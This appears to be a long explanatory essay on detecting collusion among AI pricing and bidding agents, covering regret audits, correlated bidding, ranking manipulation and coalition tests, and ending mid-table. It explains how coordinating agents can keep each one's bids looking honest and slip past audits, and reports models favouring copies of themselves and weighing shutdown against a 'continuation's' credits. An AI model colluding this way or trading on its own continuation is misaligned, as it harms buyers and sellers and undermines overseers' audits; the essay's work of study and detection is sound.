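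To avoid mistaking incompetence for collusion, Fish and colleagues first tested their models alone in the market. GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods in all three of its runs, while the other models did much worse. Even so, some GPT-4 pairs later charged more than the monopoly price. A well-informed cartel would not do that, since both firms could earn more by charging less.

Firms can also charge high prices because buyers have few alternatives, an advantage economists call market power. Even the competitive price of 1.47 is 47 percent above cost, because some customers prefer one firm's product and will pay extra for it.

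### Three further tests in an electricity market

Market power is especially strong in electricity, where a congested power line can leave only one nearby generator with spare capacity to serve customers. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate market power from collusion. They simulated four generators, each run by an agent that learned over 100,000 rounds how to bid, in 18 versions of a small network. Markups were generally modest when the power lines had unlimited capacity and much higher when capacity was limited.

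From the versions with high prices, the researchers picked three for closer study and applied three tests:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to go after short-term profit and watched whether the others temporarily lowered their bids, made the move less profitable, and then returned to their old bids.
- **Shortsightedness.** They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit, which should make collusion harder to sustain.
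- **Best response.** They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. If the agents had been colluding, the generators that switched first should gain initially but end up with less than before.

Two of the markets, both with low demand, passed all three tests, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou consider them consistent with tacit collusion. The third, with medium demand, looked just as suspicious as the others by price alone but passed none of the tests. The researchers attribute its high prices to market power.

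The shortsightedness test gave weaker support than the other two. The researchers had expected shortsighted agents to bid lower, but bids did not consistently fall. They still counted the result as evidence of collusion because the punishments disappeared, so this test partly repeated the punishment test. High bids from agents that could barely remember or plan also suggest that congestion caused some of the high prices, even in the two low-demand markets.

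All three tests require control over the agents. A competition authority can rarely force a firm's live pricing agent to cut its price, or retrain the agent without a memory.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang designed an audit that uses a single seller's records. It relies on regret, the extra profit the seller could have made with different prices, given what its rivals charged and what buyers wanted.

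The auditor considers replacement rules, such as "charge 0.52 whenever you charged 0.60". Let pₜ be the price in round t, c the seller's cost, xₜ(p) the amount it would have sold at price p, and σ a replacement rule. Over T rounds, the seller's calibrated regret is

R = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one buyer arrives each round. The buyer values each of two sellers' products at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the better deal or nothing. The sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If they collude, they charge 0.60 and 0.66.

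At the collusive prices, the first seller makes a sale in about 34 of every 100 rounds and earns 0.171 per round. If it had charged 0.52, it would have made a sale in 42 of every 100 rounds and earned 0.177 per round. Its regret is therefore about 0.006 per round, compared with close to zero at the competitive prices.

If the seller always charged 0.60, the auditor can't learn how many units it would have sold at 0.52. So the seller's program must choose its prices partly at random, and record each round's price, its sales, and the probability of each price it might have chosen. Suppose it charges 0.52 in a random 5 percent of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it would make about 211 sales at that price. The auditor counts each sale 20 times, because the program charged 0.52 in only one round out of 20. That gives an estimate of 4,220 sales if the seller had charged 0.52 in every round, or 0.42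 per round.

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost either, so it calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest figure. The seller passes if that figure is below a set threshold. The auditor doesn't need to see the program's code.

This version of the audit can fail honest sellers that never charge certain prices, for example because they prefer prices ending in 99. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore lets the auditor fill in the missing outcomes at those prices by assuming the highest regret that fits the data. A seller that still passes has shown that its regret is low.

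A colluding seller gives up profit by pricing above the level that would earn it the most, given what its rivals charge. A seller with low regret gives up little profit this way, so low regret is a sign that it isn't colluding. Such a seller can pass the test whatever its rivals do, and it may raise prices when they do if demand has risen for everyone, as when hotels charge more on busy weekdays. The missing-bids test for Japanese procurement uses the same idea but also requires the rivals' bids.

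The audit checks replacements for each price separately because a simpler comparison with the best single price would miss some collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than any single price would bring, so the simpler comparison shows no regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66. The 2025 paper adds that a rival can manipulate many programs that meet only the simpler standard into charging high prices, even without private information about buyers.

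### Objections to regret audits

A colluding seller can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the example, a price of 0.60 would be the seller's best reply to 0.66 if its cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.1. An auditor who considered 0.26 a plausible cost would find no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang observed this problem with Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers showed high regret when the auditor used a narrow and accurate range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They conclude that an authority may need to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, even though it had hoped to avoid needing that information. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same from round to round.

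As with the missing-bids test, honest sellers can fail because they price badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this, but argue that an authority can fairly hold sellers to the standard because programs that meet it already exist. They also show how to adapt any good pricing program to collect the data the audit needs, with little loss of performance. Their argument about fairness is less reassuring for language-model agents, whose prices can depend heavily on a sentence in the prompt.

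The audit would also be stricter than current US law, which does not make tacit coordination illegal by itself. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects rivals to match any cut may be acting entirely in its own long-run interest. It would still fail the audit, because regret is calculated with the rivals' prices held fixed. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues answer that pricing programs, unlike managers, can be required to meet such a standard.

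Real bids also vary in ways an auditor can't explain, so even honest bidders show some regret, and the threshold has to be high enough for them to pass. Xu and colleagues argue that bidders would then also pass if they coordinated only how their bids vary together and left each bidder's own price pattern unchanged. In their simulations, such bidders showed no more regret than honest ones, although the researchers have not proved that this holds in general.

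## Can agents coordinate while each one's bids look competitive?

A ring normally changes what each member bids. In the advertising auction, A bid 45 instead of 60 when it was in a ring with B, and a seller who knew how honest agents bid could eventually notice this from A's bids alone. In a July 2026 preprint, Xu and colleagues consider coordination in which each agent's bids keep exactly the pattern an honest agent's would have, and only the way the agents' bids move together changes. A test based on one agent's bid history then flags a coordinating agent exactly as often as an honest one, however long the history is.

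### The same bids, paired differently

Suppose two agents bid for an item, and each bid is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The higher bid wins and sets the price. Each agent bids 1/2 on average, but the average price also depends on how the two bids are related.

For any two bids a and b, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

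The first part always averages 1/2, so only the gap matters.

| How the bids move | Average gap | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Together (B always bids the same as A) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independently | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| In opposition (B bids 0.9 when A bids 0.1) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A seller who expects independent bids loses a quarter of its revenue if the bids move together. This is the worst case for the seller because the gap between the bids can't be smaller than zero.

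### Why one agent's history is no help

The proof takes one line. Let X be A's whole bid history, and let R be the set of histories that a test treats as suspicious. Coordination of this kind doesn't change the distribution of X, so

P(X is in R, given coordination) = P(X is in R, given honest bidding)

The left side is the test's power, and the right side is its false-positive rate. A test that flags 5 percent of honest agents will also flag 5 percent of coordinating ones, whether it uses 100 bids or 100 million. More data doesn't help because it only makes a small difference easier to distinguish from chance, and here there is no difference. Testing every agent separately doesn't help either, since the expected number of flags is the same with and without coordination.

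An experiment in *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) illustrates the point, although it wasn't about collusion. Language models bid on behalf of outdoor brands for a sponsored place in a chatbot's answer. For any given customer question, two brands' bids rose and fell together as demand changed, with a correlation of 0.66. Sheng and Guo then shuffled one brand's bids among the demand levels for the same question, which reduced the correlation to zero. The shuffled bids were the same numbers in a different order, so nobody could detect the change from their distribution.

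### When the coalition gains what the seller loses

If both agents value the item at 1 and no one else bids, one of them always wins, so they gain whatever the seller loses. The average price falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and their combined profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Outside competition can reverse this. Suppose the same two agents face an outsider that always bids 0.9. When they bid independently, at least one of them bids more than 0.9 in 19 auctions out of 100. When their bids move together, that happens in only 10, so the outsider wins more often. In both cases the agents pay about 0.95 on average when they win, so winning less often cuts their combined profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050 per auction. The seller's revenue also falls, from 0.9097 to 0.9050.

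Xu and colleagues find that the coalition does gain when the outsiders' bids also vary in ways that public information doesn't explain. In their simulations, each agent's value for the item lies between 0 and 1, and its bid depends on that value plus unexplained variation. The table compares agents whose unexplained variation is independent with coalitions whose members' variation has a correlation of 0.9. The variation has a typical size of 0.1.

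| Coalition members | Outsiders | Coalition's gain | Seller's loss | Share of auctions the coalition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0395 | 0.0151 | 100% in both cases |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0034 | 50.0% falls to 48.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 33.4% falls to 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0113 | 0.0070 | 60.0% falls to 57.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0221 | 0.0134 | 71.5% falls to 68.3% |

When no outsiders bid, the coalition gains more than the seller loses because the item goes more often to the member that values it more. When each agent's bid varies independently, the agent that values the item less sometimes outbids the other by chance. Shared variation raises or lowers both bids together, so it doesn't change which one is higher.

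The seller loses little when some bidders are outside the ring. Two members facing two outsiders cost the seller less than 1 percent of its revenue, while the ring of A and B in the advertising auction cut the average price by 15 percent. Agents can't use the more profitable kinds of collusion if each one's own bids must look honest.

### What the proof does not cover

The proof applies only to tests that use one agent's bids and no other data. A record of which bids won also contains information about the rival. In the two-bidder example, a bid of 0.9 beats an independent rival 90 percent of the time. If the rival always matches the agent's bid and a coin toss settles ties, a bid of 0.9 wins only half the time. The seller's revenue is also informative, because an average price of 1/2 is too low for two independent agents that bid this way.

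The most direct check is to correlate the agents' residual bids, as Bajari and Ye did with paving firms. This test can detect the coordination and becomes more sensitive with more bids.

Procurement researchers have long compared bidders with one another, although Xu and colleagues say that empirical work on algorithmic collusion tests only whether prices are too high. Their description fairly fits the profit index used in pricing experiments. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reviews three groups of tests that compare bidders, including the missing-bids test and the test for auctions that go to a second round. In Japanese data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95 percent of the time, even when the first round was nearly a tie. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time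 when their first bids were close, as honest rivals would.

The remaining group compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If bidding is competitive, chance decides very close auctions, so the two sets of firms should be alike. In the Ohio milk auctions around Cincinnati, narrow winners were much more likely than narrow losers to be the dairy that already held the contract. Elsewhere in Ohio, narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be that dairy.

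These tests might still miss the coordination that Xu and colleagues describe. The second-round test and the comparison of narrow winners and losers both check for signs that a ring chose the winner in advance, but two agents' bids can rise and fall together without either agent being the chosen winner.

If a common influence on the agents' bids persists from one round to the next, an observer may also find evidence of it in a single agent's history, because a high bid in one round makes a high bid in the next more likely. Xu and colleagues simulated an influence that carried over to different degrees. The correlation between an agent's consecutive bids was 0.40 when half of the influence carried over each round, and zero when none did. Honest agents can show the same pattern if demand changes slowly, so an observer would have to account for demand first.

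Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark remains a common recommendation. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a later paper on pricing agents, suggests checking whether prices settle above that benchmark, but warns that this may not identify which agent is responsible. Agents that kept their own prices in the competitive pattern would pass the check.

### Regret audits

The proof also does not cover the audit that Hartline and colleagues designed, because that audit uses a seller's sales as well as its prices, and sales depend on rivals' prices. Xu and colleagues therefore make a separate argument about regret in auctions.

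Suppose each of two agents bids half its value plus a shift s that is the same for both. One agent values the item at v and considers a bid of c. Its rival's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so over most of the range c wins with probability 2(c − s). The expected profit is

(v − c) × 2(c − s)

which is greatest at c = v/2 + s/2. If the shift raises the rival's bid by 0.10, an agent does best by raising its own by 0.05. A coordinating agent raises it by the full 0.10, so it gives up some profit and shows regret.

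But the honest agents in this model show even more regret, because their bids contain the same amount of unexplained variation and none of it is a useful response to the rival. With variation of 0.1, the honest agents' regret is 0.0084 per auction, compared with about 0.0024 for agents whose variation has a correlation of 0.9. Any threshold lenient enough to pass the honest agents would also pass the coordinating ones.

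This argument depends on honest agents bidding erratically. Variation that looks random to an auditor may be a sensible response to private information, such as a forecast the auditor hasn't seen. Honest agents would then show little regret, and coordinating agents might stand out.

Hartline and colleagues require regret to shrink towards zero as rounds accumulate, so they wouldn't set the threshold high enough to pass erratic bidders indefinitely. The erratic honest agents and the coalition would both eventually fail, and the audit couldn't distinguish them. The audit also assumes a constant cost, which doesn't fit bidders that value each item differently.

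The same calculation suggests that profit-seeking agents might not keep coordinating in this way. If both agents kept switching to their best reply, their response to the shared shift would halve each time until they bid independently. Copies of one language model might instead bid alike because they share the same training.

### Do copies of a language model bid alike?

To find out, Xu and colleagues had 20 language models from 19 developers bid on the same stream of trading orders. They deployed each model with three different prompts, making 60 agents. Each agent bid for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

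The researchers then correlated the agents' residual bids, using the residuals that each of three hypothetical auditors would calculate:

- **Weak:** uses two features, the order's size and the market's volatility.
- **Middle:** adds urgency, complexity, the number of competing bidders and the quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices).
- **Strong:** uses all six features with their squares and the interactions between them, and predicts each bid from other rounds so that it doesn't fit the data too closely.

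The main result comes from a temperature of 0.3. With the strong auditor, the average correlation was +0.053 between copies of the same model (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and +0.0001 between different models. With the weak auditor, different models had a correlation of +0.023, which disappeared once the auditor accounted for all six features.

The correlation between copies fell as temperature rose:

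| Temperature | Weak auditor | Middle auditor | Strong auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.147 | +0.084 | +0.070 |
| 0.3 | +0.110 | +0.059 | +0.053 |
| 0.6 | +0.066 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| 1.0 | +0.028 | +0.007 | −0.008 |
| 1.4 | +0.028 | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The decline is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's results, only about two in a thousand shuffles produced a trend as strong as the strong auditor's. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature to weaken the link between copies. But agents' bids also became more spread out at higher temperatures, and a bidder that adds random variation to its bids generally earns less.

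However, the correlation between copies is very weak (+0.053), so one copy's residuals explain only about 0.3 percent of the variation in another's. Over 200 rounds, two unrelated agents would typically show a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction by chance, so the effect is visible only in the average over many pairs. The correlation also differed between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05 with the strong auditor.

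The headline temperature is also the only one of the five where the strong auditor's confidence interval excludes zero. The average is higher at temperature 0, but the developers' results vary so much that the interval includes zero. The trend across temperatures is therefore better supported than most of the individual figures.

Many of the models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results may not carry over to current models. The researchers also left out models that made nearly the same bid every time. They don't estimate how much a correlation this small would cost a seller, because the answer depends too much on the choice of auditor. As of early October 2026, the preprint appears to have no published replies.

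### Why other studies find much stronger correlations

Xu and colleagues contrast their near-zero figure for different models with research on forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Xu and colleagues say this is because forecasting questions, unlike bids, have a correct answer that all competent models approach.

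A simpler explanation may be that the forecasting study measured error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. If two models both give a probability of around 50 percent, both will be about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be strongly correlated even if the models share only their uncertainty. The two studies therefore measure different things, and we can learn little from the contrast about whether models bid alike.

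Sheng and Guo's correlation of 0.66 between brands arose because every agent received the same signal about demand, which the platform didn't see. The signal's effect depended heavily on the agents' instructions. Across seven styles of prompt and two models, the correlation was 0.78 for agents that judged the customer's conversation and 0.06 for agents told to calculate their bids. A seller who compared those correlations could easily mistake a difference in prompting for a difference in collusion.

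More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on what we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. The three auditors illustrate this by getting different results from the same set of bids. At a temperature of 0.3, the weak auditor finds copies twice as similar to each other as the strong auditor does.

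A seller can sometimes benefit from correlated bids without knowing why they are correlated. Sheng and Guo designed an auction that uses each agent's bid to estimate what the item is worth to the others, then uses those estimates to adjust the winner's price. It earned 9.2 percent more than a similar auction that treated the agents' values as independent, and this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the bids to remove the correlation. They proved that honest bidding is the best strategy for an agent acting alone. But with two bidders, a low bid from one reduces the price the other pays, so a coalition could gain by bidding dishonestly.

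## What does a complete ranking reveal that a single choice does not?

People often ask AI agents to rank options instead of bidding on them. An employer might ask an agent to rank suppliers by merit, or a platform might ask several agents to rank tasks by preference. An agent that wants to help a partner can keep its first choice unchanged and move the partner's favourites up the rest of the list. This can still do harm, because an employer will turn to the second supplier if the first drops out.

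A simple model shows how much cooperation a ranking can reveal. Suppose an agent gives each option x the score

score(x) = u(x) + λv(x)

where u(x) is what the option is worth to the agent and v(x) is what it is worth to the partner. The cooperation weight λ is how much the agent counts a partner's gain relative to its own, so a purely self-interested agent has a λ of zero.

Now take two options, x and y. The agent itself prefers x, but the partner prefers y. The agent will rank y above x if

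λ > [u(x) − u(y)] / [v(y) − v(x)]

which is the agent's own loss from swapping the two, divided by the partner's gain. If both prefer the same option, no positive λ changes the order. The smallest λ that changes the ranking is therefore the lowest value of this ratio among the pairs on which the two disagree.

Suppose options A, B, C and D are worth 10, 6, 5 and 1 to the agent, and 0, 1, 5 and 2 to its partner. The two agents agree that C is better than D and disagree on the other five pairs.

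| Swap | Agent's loss | Partner's gain | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C above B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C above A | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B above A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D above A | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| D above B | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Let λ be the weight an agent gives its partner's gains relative to its own. When λ is below 0.25, the agent reports the ranking A, B, C, D, as a self-interested agent would. When λ is between 0.25 and 1, it reports A, C, B, D. An observer who sees only the top choice sees A in both cases. The top choice changes only when λ is above 1, which means the agent values its partner's gains more than its own.

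### Why longer lists help

Adding an option can lower the threshold but never raise it, because all the old pairs remain and the new option forms a pair with each of the others. Four options make 6 pairs, and 20 make 190. More pairs make it more likely that some swap hurts the agent very little and helps the partner a lot.

Suppose each option's values to the agent and to the partner are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The full ranking typically changes once λ reaches about 0.046 with ten options, or about 0.011 with twenty. The top choice typically changes at about 0.58 with ten options and 0.30 with twenty. Doubling the number of options therefore cuts the threshold for the full ranking to about a quarter, but the threshold for the top choice only to about half.

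These figures assume the observer knows the agent's values exactly. The first options to swap places are usually ones the agent values almost equally, so a small error in the observer's estimates could make an honest ranking look like a cooperative one.

### Cooperation or shared taste

In practice, the observer seldom knows what the options are worth to the agent. In the example, an agent with a λ of 0.5 gives the four options scores of 10, 6.5, 7.5 and 2. A self-interested agent whose own values matched those scores would report the same ranking. The two agents would also rank any shorter list of these options the same way, so asking for more rankings would not help. The observer can't tell whether the agent ranked C so high to help its partner or because it likes C too.

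Researchers have disagreed over this problem in the Eurovision Song Contest, where countries award points to each other's songs. From 1975, each country gave 12 points to its favourite, 10 to the next, and 8 down to 1 to the eight after that. *Examining collusion and voting biases between countries during the Eurovision Song Contest* (Mantzaris, Rein and Hopkins, 2017) studies juries' votes from 1957 to 2017. It defines collusion as two countries each giving the other significantly more points over several years than a random allocation would. Earlier work using the same approach had identified pairs such as Greece and Cyprus.

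In a contest with 25 countries, a country that allocates its points at random gives each rival about 2.4 points on average. This null model doesn't account for the possibility that some songs are better than others, or that neighbouring countries like the same music. Two countries that regularly sent good songs could each give the other more than 2.4 points on average without favouring each other.

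Ginsburgh and Noury (2008), in *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, tested for vote trading more directly, using contests from 1975 to 2003. They asked whether a country gives more points to a rival that gave it more points in the previous contest. They controlled for song quality using the points a song received from countries outside its voting bloc. Each extra point received was associated with 0.026 extra points in return, which was just statistically significant. When they also controlled for differences in language and culture, the figure fell to 0.014 and was no longer significant. They conclude that the apparent vote trading is sincere voting by countries with similar tastes.

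The effect was tiny even before that adjustment, since ten extra points brought only about a quarter of a point in return. But the study doesn't rule out trading. Countries may prefer to trade points with neighbours that share their culture, so accounting for culture could hide some of the trading. These regressions also test for repayment in the next contest, so they could miss two countries that exchanged points in the same year.

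### A trusted baseline ranking

An observer can separate cooperation from taste by comparing an agent's ranking with one the observer trusts to be honest. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) measured how much such a baseline can help detect people who rank their rivals dishonestly to benefit themselves, as students might when they grade each other on a curve.

The experiment was a game with 20 positions, each with a different value from 1 to 20. Each player held one position, saw the values of four others, and ranked those four. The game combined all the rankings into a final order by giving points for each place. The researchers told 55 students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own final place. In the first four rounds the other players were honest bots, and in the fifth the students played against each other.

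The test calculates how much each player's ranking helps that player's own entry, compared with a random ranking of the same four rivals. It then randomly reassigns the entries among the players many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the rankings help the players' real entries more than they help nearly all of the reassigned ones, the test flags the group. Stelmakh and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 5 percent and ran the test with and without the correct order as a baseline.

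| Round | Detected with baseline | Detected without baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

Without the baseline, the test evaluated each student's ranking against those of other students who were also manipulating theirs. A manipulation that would have worked against honest students often gained nothing against manipulative ones, so the test missed it. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor results in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of who ranked whom.

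The test detects manipulation in a group but does not identify the manipulators. The organiser can specify which entries each person has an interest in, so the same calculation could check whether rankings favour a suspected partner's entry. But the guarantee about false positives holds only if honest differences of opinion are unrelated to that entry. Agents that share a model might violate this condition just by having similar tastes.

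The observer might also build a baseline for an AI agent by running a copy of it without a partner. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's values from its choices. It uses the same formula as the simple version of Porter and Zona's test on highway bids, but replaces a firm's distance from the job with an option's value to the model. If B is worth 1 unit more to the model than C, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose B, so it picks B over C 73 percent of the time. When a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices follow this formula exactly. An observer can read an open model's values from its internal scores and estimate a closed model's values from repeated choices.

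The study's estimates of attitudes to risk differ by nearly a factor of four between model families, so a baseline from one model may be a poor guide to another. The estimates also describe a model's preferences before it reasons, so an agent that reasons carefully before ranking could honestly rank differently. Whatever the method, the observer has to assume that the agent ranked honestly when it gave the baseline and has learned nothing relevant since.

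### Changing only the partner's stakes

The observer can avoid estimating the agent's values by keeping them fixed and changing what the partner stands to gain. In the example, an agent with a λ of 0.5 reports A, C, B, D. If C becomes worthless to the partner, C's score falls from 7.5 to 5, and the agent moves it back below B. A self-interested agent that preferred C to B would leave its ranking unchanged.

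The comparison is more sensitive when the partner has more to gain. If every option is worth ten times as much to the partner, the ranking changes at a λ of 0.025 instead of 0.25, and the top choice changes at 0.1 instead of 1.

This method assumes that the agent can learn nothing from the partner's stakes about what an option is worth to the agent itself. If a supplier becomes more valuable to the partner because its service has improved, an honest agent may also rank that supplier higher. The method also assumes that the agent knows the partner's stakes have changed and doesn't expect the partner to repay the favour, since a purely self-interested agent may respond to those stakes if it expects repayment.

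In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate these motives in three recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played an agent that earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round to keep running. It chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another agent. The researchers used these choices to estimate an exchange rate, where 1 means the model values the other agent's credits as much as its own. This rate is similar to λ, although the models chose from short menus and did not rank long lists.

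In the basic version, the other agent would not learn of the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol had an exchange rate of 1 when the prompt described the other agent as its own continuation, a fork of itself, or having similar goals, and a lower rate for other agents. The rate went up when the researchers said that future partners would see its decisions, so some of its generosity seems to depend on reputation.

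Another comparison is harder to explain by self-interest. The prompts for "continuation" and "fork" differed only in that word, and both described an agent that shared everything in the conversation so far. GPT-5.6 Sol usually agreed to be shut down if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would. Since the continuation and the fork were equally able to repay the model or pursue its goals, Perrault and Wilder infer that it cared more about an agent described as closer to itself.

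Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other agent as much as its own, and making its decisions public changed little. Regard for others therefore doesn't by itself show that a coalition exists. An observer who measured Fable's λ for a single partner would get a value near 1 and could mistake general altruism for collusion. Comparing the agent's λ for the suspected partner with its λ for a stranger would be more informative.

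Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in framing can greatly alter what these models do, so the exchange rates may not hold in other settings. The environment was also plainly artificial. In the basic version, GLM 5.3 mentioned a possible test or simulation in 19 percent of sampled responses.

### Unusual agreement between rankings

If the observer has no baseline and can't change anyone's stakes, it can still compare the agents' rankings with one another. The usual measure is the Kendall tau distance d, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Kendall's tau converts this to a scale from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones:

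τ = 1 − 2d / (number of pairs)

Suppose two agents rank six suppliers and disagree on two of the 15 pairs. Their tau is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73. Six suppliers can be ordered in 720 ways, and only 20 of those orders are at least that close to any given order. Agents choosing orders at random would therefore agree at least this closely about 2.8 percent of the time.

Honest agents don't rank at random, though. If some suppliers really are better, competent agents will tend to agree. The Mallows model is a null model that allows for this, and Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, compare its role for rankings to that of the normal distribution. It assumes a central ranking π*, from which each agent departs at random. The probability of a ranking π is

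P(π) = φ^d(π, π*) / Z

where d(π, π*) is its Kendall tau distance from the central ranking and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The spread φ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 every agent reports the central ranking, and at 1 every order is equally likely. At 0.5, each additional pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability.

The choice of null model can greatly affect how suspicious agreement looks. Two agents ranking six suppliers at random would submit identical lists about once in 720 attempts, while two honest, independent agents that follow the Mallows model with a φ of 0.5 would do so about once in 91.

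With complete rankings, an observer can check whether two agents depart from the central ranking in the same places, as well as how much they agree overall. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, there are three ways to swap one neighbouring pair, and the Mallows model treats them as equally likely. Suppose two agents each rank ten such lists and make exactly one of these swaps in each list. Independent agents should make the same swap on about three of the ten lists. They would match on eight or more in only about 3 out of 1,000 sets of ten lists.

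That calculation can still make honest agents look collusive. If B and C are nearly tied and the other options are not, honest agents will often make the same swap. An agent with a small λ also tends to swap near-ties first, so weak cooperation shows up in the pairs that honest agents order least reliably. *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) discusses a generalised Mallows model that gives each option its own spread, which would help with this problem. It also proves that if the central ranking is known, a single ranking is enough to estimate φ, with an error that shrinks as the list gets longer.

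The observer can't safely use the same φ for lists of different lengths. With a φ of 0.5, agents disagree with the central ranking on about 27 percent of pairs in a list of four, but only 9 percent in a list of twenty. Boehmer and colleagues found that real rankings do not become more alike in this way as lists get longer. A screen calibrated on short lists would greatly overestimate how closely honest agents agree on long ones, so a coalition's agreement could look normal.

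When there are many agents, an observer can sort their rankings into clusters. One way is to fit a mixture of Mallows models, in which each group has its own central ranking, and estimate which group each ranking most likely came from. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, learning such a mixture requires far more rankings than learning a single Mallows model. A tight cluster could be a coalition or, equally, agents that run on the same AI model.

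### Searching for a coalition directly

Agents can have strong reasons to coordinate their rankings. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which agents take turns receiving their favourite remaining item. An agent that misreports its preferences alone can at most double its benefit, but two that misreport together can multiply one's benefit without limit while leaving the other no worse off.

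Even so, few studies try to identify coalitions directly from complete rankings, and there is little evidence that this works on real coalitions. The closest is *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2014), which starts with a group of suspects and the votes they cast. It tests whether the suspects could have had true preferences, different from their votes, that gave them a reason to lie. This means they must have preferred the actual winner to another candidate who would have won if they had voted honestly.

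Suppose five agents rank suppliers X, Y and Z, and a supplier gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. Three agents report Y, X, Z, and the two suspected of colluding report X, Z, Y. X wins with 7 points to Y's 6. If the suspects' true order was X, Y, Z, honest rankings would have given Y the win with 8 points to 7. The suspects may have put Y last to help X, but their first choices alone would give no sign of this, because they would choose X either way.

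The suspects can reply that they really do think Y is the worst. Dey and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this, because only the voters know their true preferences, so they refer only to possible manipulators. For several common voting rules, including the points system above, they give efficient ways to check whether a group could have manipulated the result. This is much weaker than showing that it probably did, since many honest groups would also meet the condition in a close vote. Dey and colleagues suggest that repeated findings against the same voters over many elections could serve as evidence, but that would still require a null model of how often honest voters are flagged.

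An organiser can also try to limit the damage without identifying the colluders. A standard way to combine rankings is to choose the order that has the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings, which is the most likely central ranking under the Mallows model. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, warn that even a small coalition can badly distort such estimates. They designed a method that tolerates a coalition of up to a tenth of the voters, even if its members see every honest ranking before submitting their own.

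If ε is the coalition's share of the voters, the error in the combined ranking is at most a constant times

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ)

The error measures how far the options have moved from their places in the honest central ranking. It is the square root of the sum of the squared moves. The bound grows as honest voters disagree more, but it doesn't grow with the number of options.

The guarantee needs at least on the order of (n/ε)² rankings, where n is the number of options and ε is the coalition's share of the voters. With ten options and a 5 percent coalition, that is 40,000 rankings before counting some further factors, so the guarantee offers little to an employer who consults five agents. Liu and Moitra also assume that honest voters depart from the central ranking independently. If most of the honest agents were copies of one model that made the same mistakes, the guarantee would no longer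 apply.

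## Can a series of choices be tested for joint optimisation?

Any single ranking is consistent with some set of private values, so an observer who doesn't know an agent's values can't tell whether it is cooperating or following its own preferences. A series of choices made at changing prices is harder to explain, because some combinations contradict every stable set of values. Economists call the search for such contradictions revealed preference analysis. Engineers have recently used the same method to test whether groups of radars or drones are working together.

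### Choices that no stable preference explains

Suppose an AI purchasing agent spends $10 a day on computing hours and data files.

| Day | Price of an hour | Price of a file | Hours bought | Files bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
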